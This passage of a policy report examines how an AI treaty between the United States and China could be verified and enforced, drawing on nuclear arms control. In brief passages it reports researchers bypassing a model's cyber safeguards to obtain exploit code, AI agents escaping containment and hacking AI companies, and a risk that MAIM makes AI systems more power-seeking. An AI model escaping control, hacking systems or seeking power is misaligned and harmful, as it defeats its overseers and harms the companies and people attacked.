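The public could see little of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed which important evidence it could and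 could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

Outsiders saw sensitive data and reached conclusions that the company might not have liked, which is fairly encouraging for a government checking its own companies. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that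 the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

China would have less reason to be satisfied, because it would have to accept an American organisation's word about an American company without most of the best evidence. If it sent its own inspectors, Anthropic would presumably show them much less than it showed METR. Anthropic also cooperated by choice, whereas a treaty has to work on a company or government that wants to hide something.

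The IAEA also keeps companies' secrets and publishes its conclusions without most of the evidence. Governments accept this largely because the agency belongs to all of them. An IAEA history from 1998 found no substantiated case of the agency leaking such information since 1970. An international AI inspectorate could aim for the same reputation for keeping secrets, but earning it would take years, and the secrets it held would be more valuable to thieves.

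Even with more openness, METR's findings would still have been uncertain, because much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to weigh it. A treaty that applied once AI had doubled the speed of research would therefore lead to disputes, even between honest parties. A limit on the number of chips would be much easier to check.

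### Is verification harder for AI than for nuclear weapons?

Mauricio Baker, who later led the six-layer study, made the best-known case for optimism in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), a report Baker wrote mostly as a contractor for OpenAI. Baker argues that with enough preparation, the main difficulties of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have already overcome.

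Baker considers three difficulties. Companies and governments would worry about revealing secrets, but almost every country has told the IAEA where its nuclear plants are, and Washington and Moscow told each other where they kept their missiles. Baker roughly calculates that inspecting data centres would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards or less. No law or precedent exists for inspecting AI, but nuclear inspectors also started with limited powers. The IAEA first inspected research reactors, then all declared facilities, and much later the Additional Protocol helped it look for secret ones.

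The argument holds only if researchers develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments set up a limited inspection system early so that they can strengthen it quickly if they become more worried. Neither condition has been met, though FlashProve is a small step towards the first.

The nuclear record supports Baker up to a point. By 2023, no country had acquired nuclear weapons while party to the NPT, although seven had pursued them. The strongest inspection system for each type of nuclear treaty had no known major failure, but Baker acknowledges that hardly anyone had seriously tried to cheat these systems. The older safeguards missed secret facilities in Iran, Libya, Syria and Iraq. In Iraq, part of the weapons programme was in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting.

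Baker also takes the difficulties one at a time and finds a nuclear agreement that dealt with a similar one, but an AI treaty would have to deal with all of them at once. The cost estimate assumes that the rules cover only very large computing projects in data centres. MIRI's later draft would cover any cluster above 16 H100s, so inspectors would have to check far more places.

Others doubt that the nuclear comparison works at all. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors could tell an SS-20 missile from an SS-25 by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No instrument can detect in advance whether an AI system will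 cause harm. Researchers are studying what happens inside these systems, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

This disagreement is partly about what a treaty should limit. Baker wants to verify how companies use large numbers of chips, which are physical objects. Fujimoto and Benz want to know whether a military AI system is dangerous, which depends on its behaviour. Both can be right, because a treaty that caps computing is easier to verify than one that bans dangerous systems, but it may miss dangerous systems. Baker and colleagues similarly note in their 2025 study that even perfect proof that a model stayed below a limit does not establish that the limit was in the right place.

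Verification may not have to be perfect, however. Katzke and Futerman argue that if a race to superintelligence is disastrous for everyone, a government will want to cheat only if it thinks the other side is cheating. Suppose each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race, while a side that cheats alone gets 2 and its victim gets nothing. (Their own table has the last two figures the wrong way round, which contradicts their text.) If *p* is the probability that the other side is complying, then holding back is the better choice when:

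10p > 2p + (1 − p)

This is true whenever *p* is greater than one in nine, so even poor inspections might give enough reassurance. But the answer depends heavily on the points, which are invented. If cheating alone were worth 9.5 points, because a government thought it could control superintelligence and dominate its rivals, *p* would have to be above two in three. Governments that fear AI less would therefore need better inspections.

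### What nobody can verify yet

The technical methods all work best on big projects. Baker and colleagues limit their study to computing that uses thousands of chips for several months, and do not claim that their layers would catch anything smaller. A researcher can test an idea on a few chips in an afternoon. If that work took up ten segments of a company's log, inspectors checking a 1% sample would miss it nine times out of ten. A laboratory too small to be required to declare its chips would have no log for them to check.

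New algorithms are even harder to detect, because a better training method may exist only in a notebook or in someone's memory. A company could develop one during a treaty and keep it until the treaty collapsed. Colleagues might report it, but inspecting equipment would not reveal it. AI has made this problem worse by doing more of the research. A model inventing a better algorithm uses chips in much the same way as one helping a customer with software, so inspectors would have to know what the model was asked to do. Scher and Thiergart consider this kind of monitoring critical to many possible rules, but difficult because inspectors would have to know about every copy of the model.

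AI models are easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. If someone steals uranium from a fuel plant, the next inventory comes up short, but someone who copies a model leaves the original in place. The best available defence is to stop the file from leaving. Sending a terabyte over a link limited to one megabyte a second would take more than eleven days, which would give guards time to notice. Inspectors have no way to find a copy once it is outside, or to prove that none exists. Whoever holds a copy still needs chips to run it, so an accurate count of the world's chips would at least limit how much work the stolen model could do.

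## What happens when a company or a state breaks the rules?

An inspector who finds a forbidden training run has no power to stop it. If a company is responsible, its own government has to act, using its police, courts and control over licences and chips. If a government is responsible, other governments can complain, impose sanctions or attack, but no higher authority can make it obey.

### Penalties inside a country

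Article IX of MIRI's draft would require penalties for banned research that are severe enough to deter it. Scher and colleagues cite the fines and prison terms that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set for disclosing nuclear secrets. They also suggest governments could explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

Existing fines for AI companies are much milder. A 2025 California law caps fines for large developers of frontier models at $1 million per violation, roughly what MIRI thinks a training run at its upper limit would cost. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

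If a company can keep its profits, a fine makes cheating a bad bet only when:

Chance of getting caught × fine > expected profit

To deter a company that expected to earn $10 billion from a forbidden model and thought it had a 50% chance of getting caught, the fine would have to be more than $20 billion. Executives would find prison sentences harder than fines to treat as a business expense. But a company that expected to build superintelligence might think it would soon be too powerful to punish.

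Licences can stop a violation before it does harm. American slaughterhouses may not operate without federal inspectors on site, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power station. Scher and colleagues cite both as precedents for monitoring data centres. If a data centre's licence let it run only while inspectors had access, the government could shut it down as soon as the company locked them out, without first proving in court that the work inside was dangerous.

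### Can Washington command an AI company?

In June 2026 the US government made one leading AI company withdraw its best models and persuaded another to hold back a release. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before wider release. The order stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing".

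A week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards, getting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

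On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to both models, even those inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspended the models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disputed the order but had no choice but to comply.

Anthropic found that several weaker models, including a Chinese one, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It has an interest in that finding, but if it is right, the order kept very little from attackers. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic also promised the government early access to important new models, staff to help test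 them and significant computing power. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as "a fragile truce".

Before that dispute was over, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed and opened a preview to about 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch in July.

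These events are strong evidence against the claim that AI companies are too powerful for governments to control. Anthropic withdrew its newest models from customers worldwide because of a letter, and OpenAI complied with a request, so the government did not need a new law or a police raid.

But the legal basis for the letter was weak. Commerce used a procedure for privately telling a company that it needs an export licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, whereas the order covered nearly all foreigners. Using a model over the internet also probably does not count as exporting it, because the user receives only answers, not the model itself. Commerce could reply that foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities by training their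 own models on its answers. But a skilled engineer can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the export rules still do not treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, and Commerce lifted it a week later. Just Security had argued earlier in the month that courts would immediately block a compulsory permit system that had no plausible basis in a statute. Commerce did cite a statute, and the order had its effect long before the argument about that statute was over.

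Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal website Lawfare. Conner had argued this at greater length in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step created a licence, but every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic and could take later requests as orders. The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank that often criticises Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already described the arrangement as involuntary.

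The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner wrote that outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction could matter to a treaty whose inspectors needed to test models. The secrecy also makes favouritism possible. The administration has been in a separate legal fight with Anthropic since February, and Conner warns that a president could approve one company's model while holding back a competitor's.

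China could not rely on a system like this to keep American companies within a treaty's limits. It would want a published law that applied to every developer and that a president could not quietly stop enforcing. The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, two bills introduced in Congress in 2026, are early attempts at such rules, according to the Center for American Progress. The events of June also concerned finished models, and nobody ordered Anthropic or OpenAI to stop training new ones, a step that MIRI's draft would require.

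### China's powers over its companies

The Chinese government has a veto over which AI products its citizens can use and what those products may output, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers the public an AI service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The rules do not cover systems a company develops but does not offer to the public, so they too control release more than training.

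Beijing can also act against companies in other ways. In November 2020, regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a financial company linked to Alibaba, two days before trading was to start. Five months later they fined Alibaba, now one of China's main AI developers, 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market position. A Chinese company has little chance of defeating the central government in court. It would therefore be easier for Beijing than for Washington to make a company obey a treaty, although foreigners would have more trouble telling whether a Chinese company had complied.

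### Moving abroad, publishing and hiding

A developer could try to escape its government's rules by moving to a country outside the treaty. It would still need chips, and American export controls on chips apply well beyond the United States. In 2020 the United States extended its export rules to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. Since 2022 the United States has also restricted the help that Americans, wherever they live, can give to advanced chip factories in China.

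These controls do not block all access to restricted chips. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) lists several examples. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations that had sought access to restricted chips through cloud services, which let a customer use a chip without importing it.

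The model would be easier to move than the chips. A Biden-era rule would have put the weights of some advanced models (the numbers that make up a trained model) on the export-control list. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, so officials would probably have to send another individual letter to stop a developer from taking its weights abroad.

Publishing a model's weights evades the rules more completely. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. US export rules exempt software that is already widely available. The government could still punish the developer, but nobody could recall the copies.

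Controls on publication must therefore apply before release to be effective, which raises free speech concerns in the United States. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing system either way. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. A treaty would not give it more room, because a treaty cannot override the Constitution.

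A company could also stay where it was and work in secret. It would then need everyone involved to keep quiet, and Scher and colleagues expect most researchers to want a legal job. The danger is greater if the company's government helps hide the work, because the people who should punish the company would be protecting it.

### What happened to North Korea and Iran

Nuclear agreements rely mainly on the UN Security Council to punish states that break the rules. The IAEA's Board refers a case to the Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions. The Board can also cut off the agency's technical help and suspend a country's membership rights, but neither measure has much effect on a government determined to build a bomb.

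North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992, inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. The IAEA, using intelligence from member states, asked for a special inspection of two undeclared sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April 1993, but the Council only urged it to reconsider. A deal with the United States then froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea withdrew from the NPT the following January.

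The Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test and 13 years after the referral. All UN members must apply the sanctions, and Scher finds that countries have largely complied, though many have broken them. North Korea has since tested five more bombs. In 2024 Russia, which was by then buying North Korean weapons, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

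Iran stayed in the treaty. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006 over years of undeclared nuclear work, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. The United States and Israel reportedly used a computer worm called Stuxnet to destroy many of Iran's centrifuges. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment and closer inspection, and most of the UN sanctions ended. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

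On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Shortly before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. A year later, inspectors still could not establish what had happened to it. The bombing damaged Iran's equipment but also left the IAEA knowing much less about the programme.

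Sanctions worked best when Iran could end them by accepting limits, and the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal made future offers of this kind less believable. Governments have also been more willing to use force against countries without nuclear weapons. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but nobody has bombed North Korea since it tested a weapon. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI, both have large nuclear arsenals, so other governments would probably be reluctant to use force against them for breaking an AI treaty.

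Private ownership could make economic penalties more effective for AI than for nuclear weapons. North Korea's weapons programme has no foreign customers to lose, whereas OpenAI and Alibaba sell to people around the world and need investors. Other governments could ban the products of a company that cheated without cutting off trade with its whole country.

### From a complaint to an air strike

MIRI's draft would deal with violations in stages:

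| Step | What could happen | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | One party asks another to explain | Acknowledgement within 36 hours and an explanation within five days |
| Challenge inspection | Inspectors whom both sides have approved visit the site | Unanimous Executive Council; access within 24 hours; at most 20 a year in each country |
| Ruling | The Council demands extra monitoring, takes away AI hardware or calls for sanctions | The Council must find a violation |
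| Protective Actions | A party sabotages, seizes or destroys AI hardware | Credible evidence; a last resort |

The middle steps would probably fail in the most important cases. The United States and China could each use their veto on the Executive Council to block an inspection at home or a ruling against themselves, whereas no single country's vote can block an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having the two countries each run their own intelligence effort and receive everything the new agency learned. But if either found evidence of cheating this way and got no satisfactory answer, it could only act outside the Council or do nothing.

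Article XII, on Protective Actions, would let a party act without the Council's approval. Except in an emergency, the party would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. After that it could use cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb a data centre. It would have to limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons and stop once the threat was over. It could not use these actions to take territory or overthrow a government. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review what it did afterwards.

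Scher and colleagues argue that states will do such things anyway if they feel threatened enough, so it is better to write down the limits. They also think clear threats deter cheating. Both arguments have some force, but no government can count on the promise not to retaliate. A country that had just lost a data centre, and perhaps the people working in it, would be under great pressure to respond. The attacker would decide for itself whether its evidence was credible, and if it was the United States or China, it could veto an unfavourable review.

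The legal basis is also disputed. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, and in 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's strike on the Iraqi reactor. States that joined the treaty could consent to such attacks on one another, though lawyers would argue about how far that consent went. But the draft would also authorise attacks on states that had not joined and so had not consented.

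A country leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT, and hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still be attacked if it then tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that these terms go beyond the precedents they found. They also mention further options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. These switches would deter withdrawal, but they would also let Beijing shut down an American company's business, and hackers would try to use them.

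### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that threats could restrain AI development without a treaty. Under mutual assured destruction, neither Cold War superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a country that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect them to sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks, and bomb data centres if those failed.

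Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states already have the means and the motive to disrupt one another's AI projects. They describe the situation they think may soon result and suggest ways to keep it stable, but deny that they are calling for attacks.

MAIM would give governments a reason to control their own companies. If an American developer's training run might provoke a Chinese attack, the U.S. government would want to know about the run in advance and might stop it. No treaty would have to define the company's duties. But the company would be deciding how much risk to take on behalf of the whole country, and it might not know what would provoke China to attack.

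*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and there may always be one who does not. It also argues that MAIM is likely to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep changing what a dangerous project requires. If MAIM did last for years, countries would want AI systems that strongly favoured their own side and policed its rivals, which could make the systems more likely to seek power for themselves. The paper accepts that MAIM could increase the risk of escalation, but notes that an unrestrained race would too.

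MAIM also lacks the clear warning that nuclear deterrence relies on. A missile launch is unmistakable, whereas a rival might notice an AI breakthrough too late or wrongly believe one has happened. Inspections could reduce that danger, but governments would have to agree to them, which raises most of the same difficulties as a treaty.

### When a government says it did not know

Suppose an AI treaty is in force, and Chinese intelligence reports that an American company is running 5,000 undeclared H100s in a Nevada warehouse. At the speed assumed earlier, the chips could reach MIRI's upper training limit in a little under six days. If China asked for an explanation, waited the full five days and then got an inspection within 24 hours, the run could already be over. The same chips would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, about a hundred times the limit, so a short delay would probably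 not be disastrous. Suppose also that the United States admits the chips exist but says the company deceived it.

This problem hardly arises with missiles, because a government cannot plausibly claim not to know about its own missiles. The draft requires each government to "prohibit and prevent" banned research by anyone in its jurisdiction. In 2007 the International Court of Justice interpreted a similar duty, to prevent genocide, as requiring states to exercise due diligence but not to guarantee success. If the same interpretation applied here, the United States might not have broken the treaty.

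The court had considered a government's claim of ignorance earlier, in the *Corfu Channel* case. In 1946, two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters and 44 sailors died. Albania denied knowing about the mines. In 1949 the judges held that Albania's control of the territory by itself neither proved that it knew nor shifted the burden of proof. But because Britain could not collect evidence inside Albania, the judges allowed it to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and the judges concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without its knowledge.

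An AI treaty could adopt a similar approach. China would have to produce credible evidence that the warehouse existed, but it wouldn't have to prove what American officials knew. The United States would then have to open the site and produce the records that only it had: the chip register, its inspection reports, the company's government contracts and any warnings from whistleblowers. If it refused, China could reasonably take the refusal as evidence that officials had known. If the warehouse was on a military base, or the company was working for an intelligence agency, few people would believe that the government knew nothing.

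In the 1980s, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Japan and its allies had agreed to block such exports, but the company falsely described the machines to get a licence. When a whistleblower reported the sale in 1985, Japanese officials asked the company about it and dropped the matter after the company denied it.

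Under American pressure, Japan finally prosecuted Toshiba Machine and two of its employees in 1987. The employees received suspended sentences, the company paid a small fine, and Japan increased the penalties for illegal exports. The US Congress banned Toshiba Machine's products for three years. Japan could at first fairly say that the company had lied to it, but that excuse became much less convincing after officials received a warning and failed to investigate. China and the United States would be less patient with each other than Japan and the United States, which were close allies.

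A proportionate response in the Nevada case would depend on the government's conduct as well as the company's. If officials had been careful and acted at once, it should be enough for them to close the site, seize the chips, secure every copy of the model, prosecute those responsible and let Chinese inspectors confirm the results. If officials had ignored warnings, China could fairly demand that the United States give up some hardware and allow closer monitoring of other American sites. If the government had taken part, sanctions on the United States itself would make sense.

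Taking away chips would be a safer response to a violation than suspending the treaty, the usual remedy in arms control. The Vienna Convention lets one party to a two-state treaty suspend it if the other seriously violates it. If the United States violated an AI treaty with China, China could then punish it by starting its own forbidden training runs, but that would increase the danger the treaty was meant to prevent.

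Article XII allows Protective Actions against a "State or other actor", so China could attack the company's site even if the US government was innocent. The action would still have to be necessary, which would be hard to argue while American police were shutting the site down. The US government could therefore protect itself and the company's neighbours by acting quickly and letting inspectors watch.

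### Would American companies obey while Chinese companies cheated?

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank sceptical of arms control, argue that a treaty would restrain only one side. They expect that American companies would more or less follow the rules, because American courts enforce the law, and that the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements as precedents. They add that China is behind in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up.

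The first part of the argument fits the events of June, when Anthropic obeyed an order it disputed. The worry is also serious because the American lead is small. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) similarly warned that Washington's limits on its own models could let Chinese rivals win. A treaty that China secretly ignored would have much the same effect as the United States stopping alone.

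Under MIRI's draft treaty, both inspectors and American intelligence agencies would look for cheating, so the United States would not have to trust China. Dodge and Hochberg argue that verification is almost impossible because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a phishing campaign. This is a good objection to a treaty that restricts how people use AI, but a weaker one to a treaty that limits the number of chips.

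The historical record is also more mixed than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. The worst Soviet cheating was under the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. American satellites spotted a forbidden Soviet radar station at Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and six years later Moscow admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the station. As Dodge and Hochberg themselves say, the Treaty of Versailles failed mainly in enforcement, because the Allies knew about Germany's violations but lacked the will to respond. An AI treaty could fail in the same way, particularly if each major power could veto action against itself.

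The United States does not always stick to international agreements, and China sometimes enforces them. The law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets an American president refuse an inspection, and the United States abandoned the 2015 Iran deal while Iran was complying. A secret project run by the US government would not be subject to the ordinary checks on private companies. China cracked down on illegal producers of CFC-11 after scientists traced the gas to its eastern provinces. Because Beijing has so much power over Chinese companies, widespread cheating by the country's AI developers would probably mean that the government had allowed it. Washington would then be facing a dishonest government, the same problem it faced in nuclear arms control.

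Dodge and Hochberg would prefer the United States to deny China and its partners advanced chips, chipmaking tools and expertise. They cite estimates that the West's lead in these could last five to ten years, and think good controls could make it last ten. But their own examples of smuggling and cloud access show how badly the current controls work. Chinese buyers would have at least as much reason to evade export controls as to evade a treaty, and without a treaty there would be no foreign inspectors in China to look for the chips.

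## Would governments agree to restrain their own AI companies?

A government saves money by scrapping a warhead, which earns nothing and is expensive to guard. But if it stopped its AI companies from training better models, it would give up economic growth, future tax revenue and possibly military power, and some of the companies would lobby against it. On this view, private ownership has changed what governments want, so even a government able to restrain its companies would choose not to.

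Private companies have profited from weapons too. In 1927 three American shipbuilders paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to go to Geneva, where the United States, Britain and Japan were discussing limits on cruisers. Shearer campaigned against an agreement, and the talks failed, though probably because the American and British navies wanted different kinds of cruiser. His lobbying may have made little difference. The public learned of the arrangement two years later, when Shearer sued the companies for more money. AI companies have far more money at stake than those shipbuilders did.

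### How much is at stake?

Scher compares the roughly $10 billion market for ozone-damaging chemicals with Nvidia's stock market value, which makes AI look 400 times bigger. Nvidia's annual sales are a fairer comparison. They were about $130 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025, or 13 times Scher's figure for the chemicals. If Scher's figure is in 1987 prices, it would be about $28 billion today, and Nvidia's sales would be less than five times as large. But Nvidia is only one AI company, and its sales have grown quickly since then.

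The two industries differ more in how much of each company's business a treaty would affect. CFCs brought in about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so it could give them up and remain a large chemical company. Products for data centres bring in nearly 90% of Nvidia's revenue, and OpenAI and Anthropic sell almost nothing but AI.

Governments probably collect less tax from AI developers than the companies' valuations suggest. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, a column in Pakistan's Express Tribune, reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025. A company with losses like that owes little or no tax on profits. A treaty would mostly take away income that governments and investors expect. Investors have already paid for that expected income, so savers and pension funds would lose money too. Mahmood also reports that Chinese AI shares had fallen 40% since June,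 a loss of more than $480 billion, and Beijing may not want to add to that loss.

Company leaders have been arguing against strict AI regulation directly to governments. At a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina in September 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told officials not to regulate "theoretical and hypothetical harm", according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). Elon Musk argued that AI could expand the world economy by 20% to 30%, and that strict rules would hinder that growth.

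US policy on chip exports also shows how hard it is for a government to put security first. A House committee said the US had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a November Reuters headline listed by the Council on Foreign Relations. Sales revenue only partly explains the approvals. Bresnick (2026) argues in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that Washington sought a "tech détente" because China's export controls on rare earth materials had frightened it.

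Military advantage is a different kind of motive because it does not depend on who owns the technology. The Pentagon would want better AI just as much if it owned OpenAI. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls for seizing "the commanding heights" of science and technology. Governments valued nuclear weapons for similar reasons and still agreed to limit them, so this motive makes an AI treaty harder to reach but does not set AI apart from nuclear weapons.

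### Why might governments agree anyway?

Some companies might welcome a limit if it also bound their rivals. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower frontier development. Mahmood attributes their call to growing public anxiety, attempts to use Anthropic's Claude for bioweapons research, and an incident in which AI agents escaped containment and hacked the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of the developers wants to slow down alone, and an international limit would solve that problem for them, much as it did for American CFC makers.

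Mahmood also suggests a self-interested motive: a slowdown would give developers an excuse to cut loss-making spending on computing. If so, the industry would not lobby together, because developers could save money by buying fewer chips under a limit, while Nvidia, which sells them, would lose orders.

The developers' support has conditions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues and that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh everything else that makes a country strong.

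The best reason for a government to accept limits is Scher's point that an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill its makers too. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks that even without trust, shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could give each side enough confidence that the other is also constrained.

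Private ownership could even strengthen the case for a treaty. In *Want AI Regulation?*, Laiq asks readers to imagine private laboratories around the world competing to build nuclear weapons during the Cold War. No government would have tolerated that for long, even if the laboratories paid a lot of tax. But most governments do not yet see AI as a comparable danger.

Beijing has its own reasons for caution. China's spy chief has warned that AI seriously threatens the Communist Party's rule, according to Mahmood. But that fear could lead to tighter control of what AI models tell Chinese citizens, which China can impose without a treaty. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that if Beijing doubts it can control frontier models, it may concentrate on putting good-enough AI into machines in settings from barracks to factories. If it did, China would have less to lose from a cap on the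 largest training runs.

### Does arms control need equals?

Even governments that fear AI may refuse to sign a treaty while one of them is ahead. Chris McGuire makes this argument in *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). He worked on Russian arms control under the first Trump administration and led US–China AI policy at Biden's National Security Council. Mahmood's column repeats much of McGuire's argument almost word for word.

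McGuire says that countries have reached bilateral agreements on strategic arms only when the two sides were roughly equal, or when one had decided that it could not win and should settle for a bad deal. Neither is true of AI. McGuire puts American developers six months to a year ahead of Chinese ones, and China still believes it can overtake them. McGuire thinks a treaty that gave up the American lead or stopped China from catching up would have no precedent.

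The nuclear agreements mostly fit. SALT II, START and New START set the same limits for both sides. The first SALT agreement, in 1972, froze the Soviet Union at about 1,600 land-based missiles and the United States at 1,054, but it did not limit the number of warheads per missile, where the United States was well ahead. McGuire counts the combination as overall parity. The INF Treaty belongs to the second situation, because the Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States only 846. According to McGuire, Mikhail Gorbachev accepted this because he had concluded that the Soviet Union could not afford the arms race.

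START may belong there too. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history of the START talks, argues that the 1991 treaty followed the American idea of a stable nuclear balance while appearing to reconcile it with the Soviet one, and that it helped tip the balance against the Soviet Union. Equal numerical limits can therefore hide an unequal result. This weakens the simple claim that arms control needs equals, but it supports McGuire's fuller version, in which the weaker side may also sign because it is losing.

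The Non-Proliferation Treaty is openly unequal, yet West Germany and Japan, which had the industry to build a bomb, accepted it. But both relied on American protection, the treaty also bound many of their neighbours, and neither was giving up a race it hoped to win. France and China, the two weaker nuclear powers that were still building up their forces, stayed out until 1992, even though the treaty would have let them keep their weapons. The NPT therefore shows that countries will accept a permanently lower rank if they get something in return, but not that a country still trying to catch up will do so.

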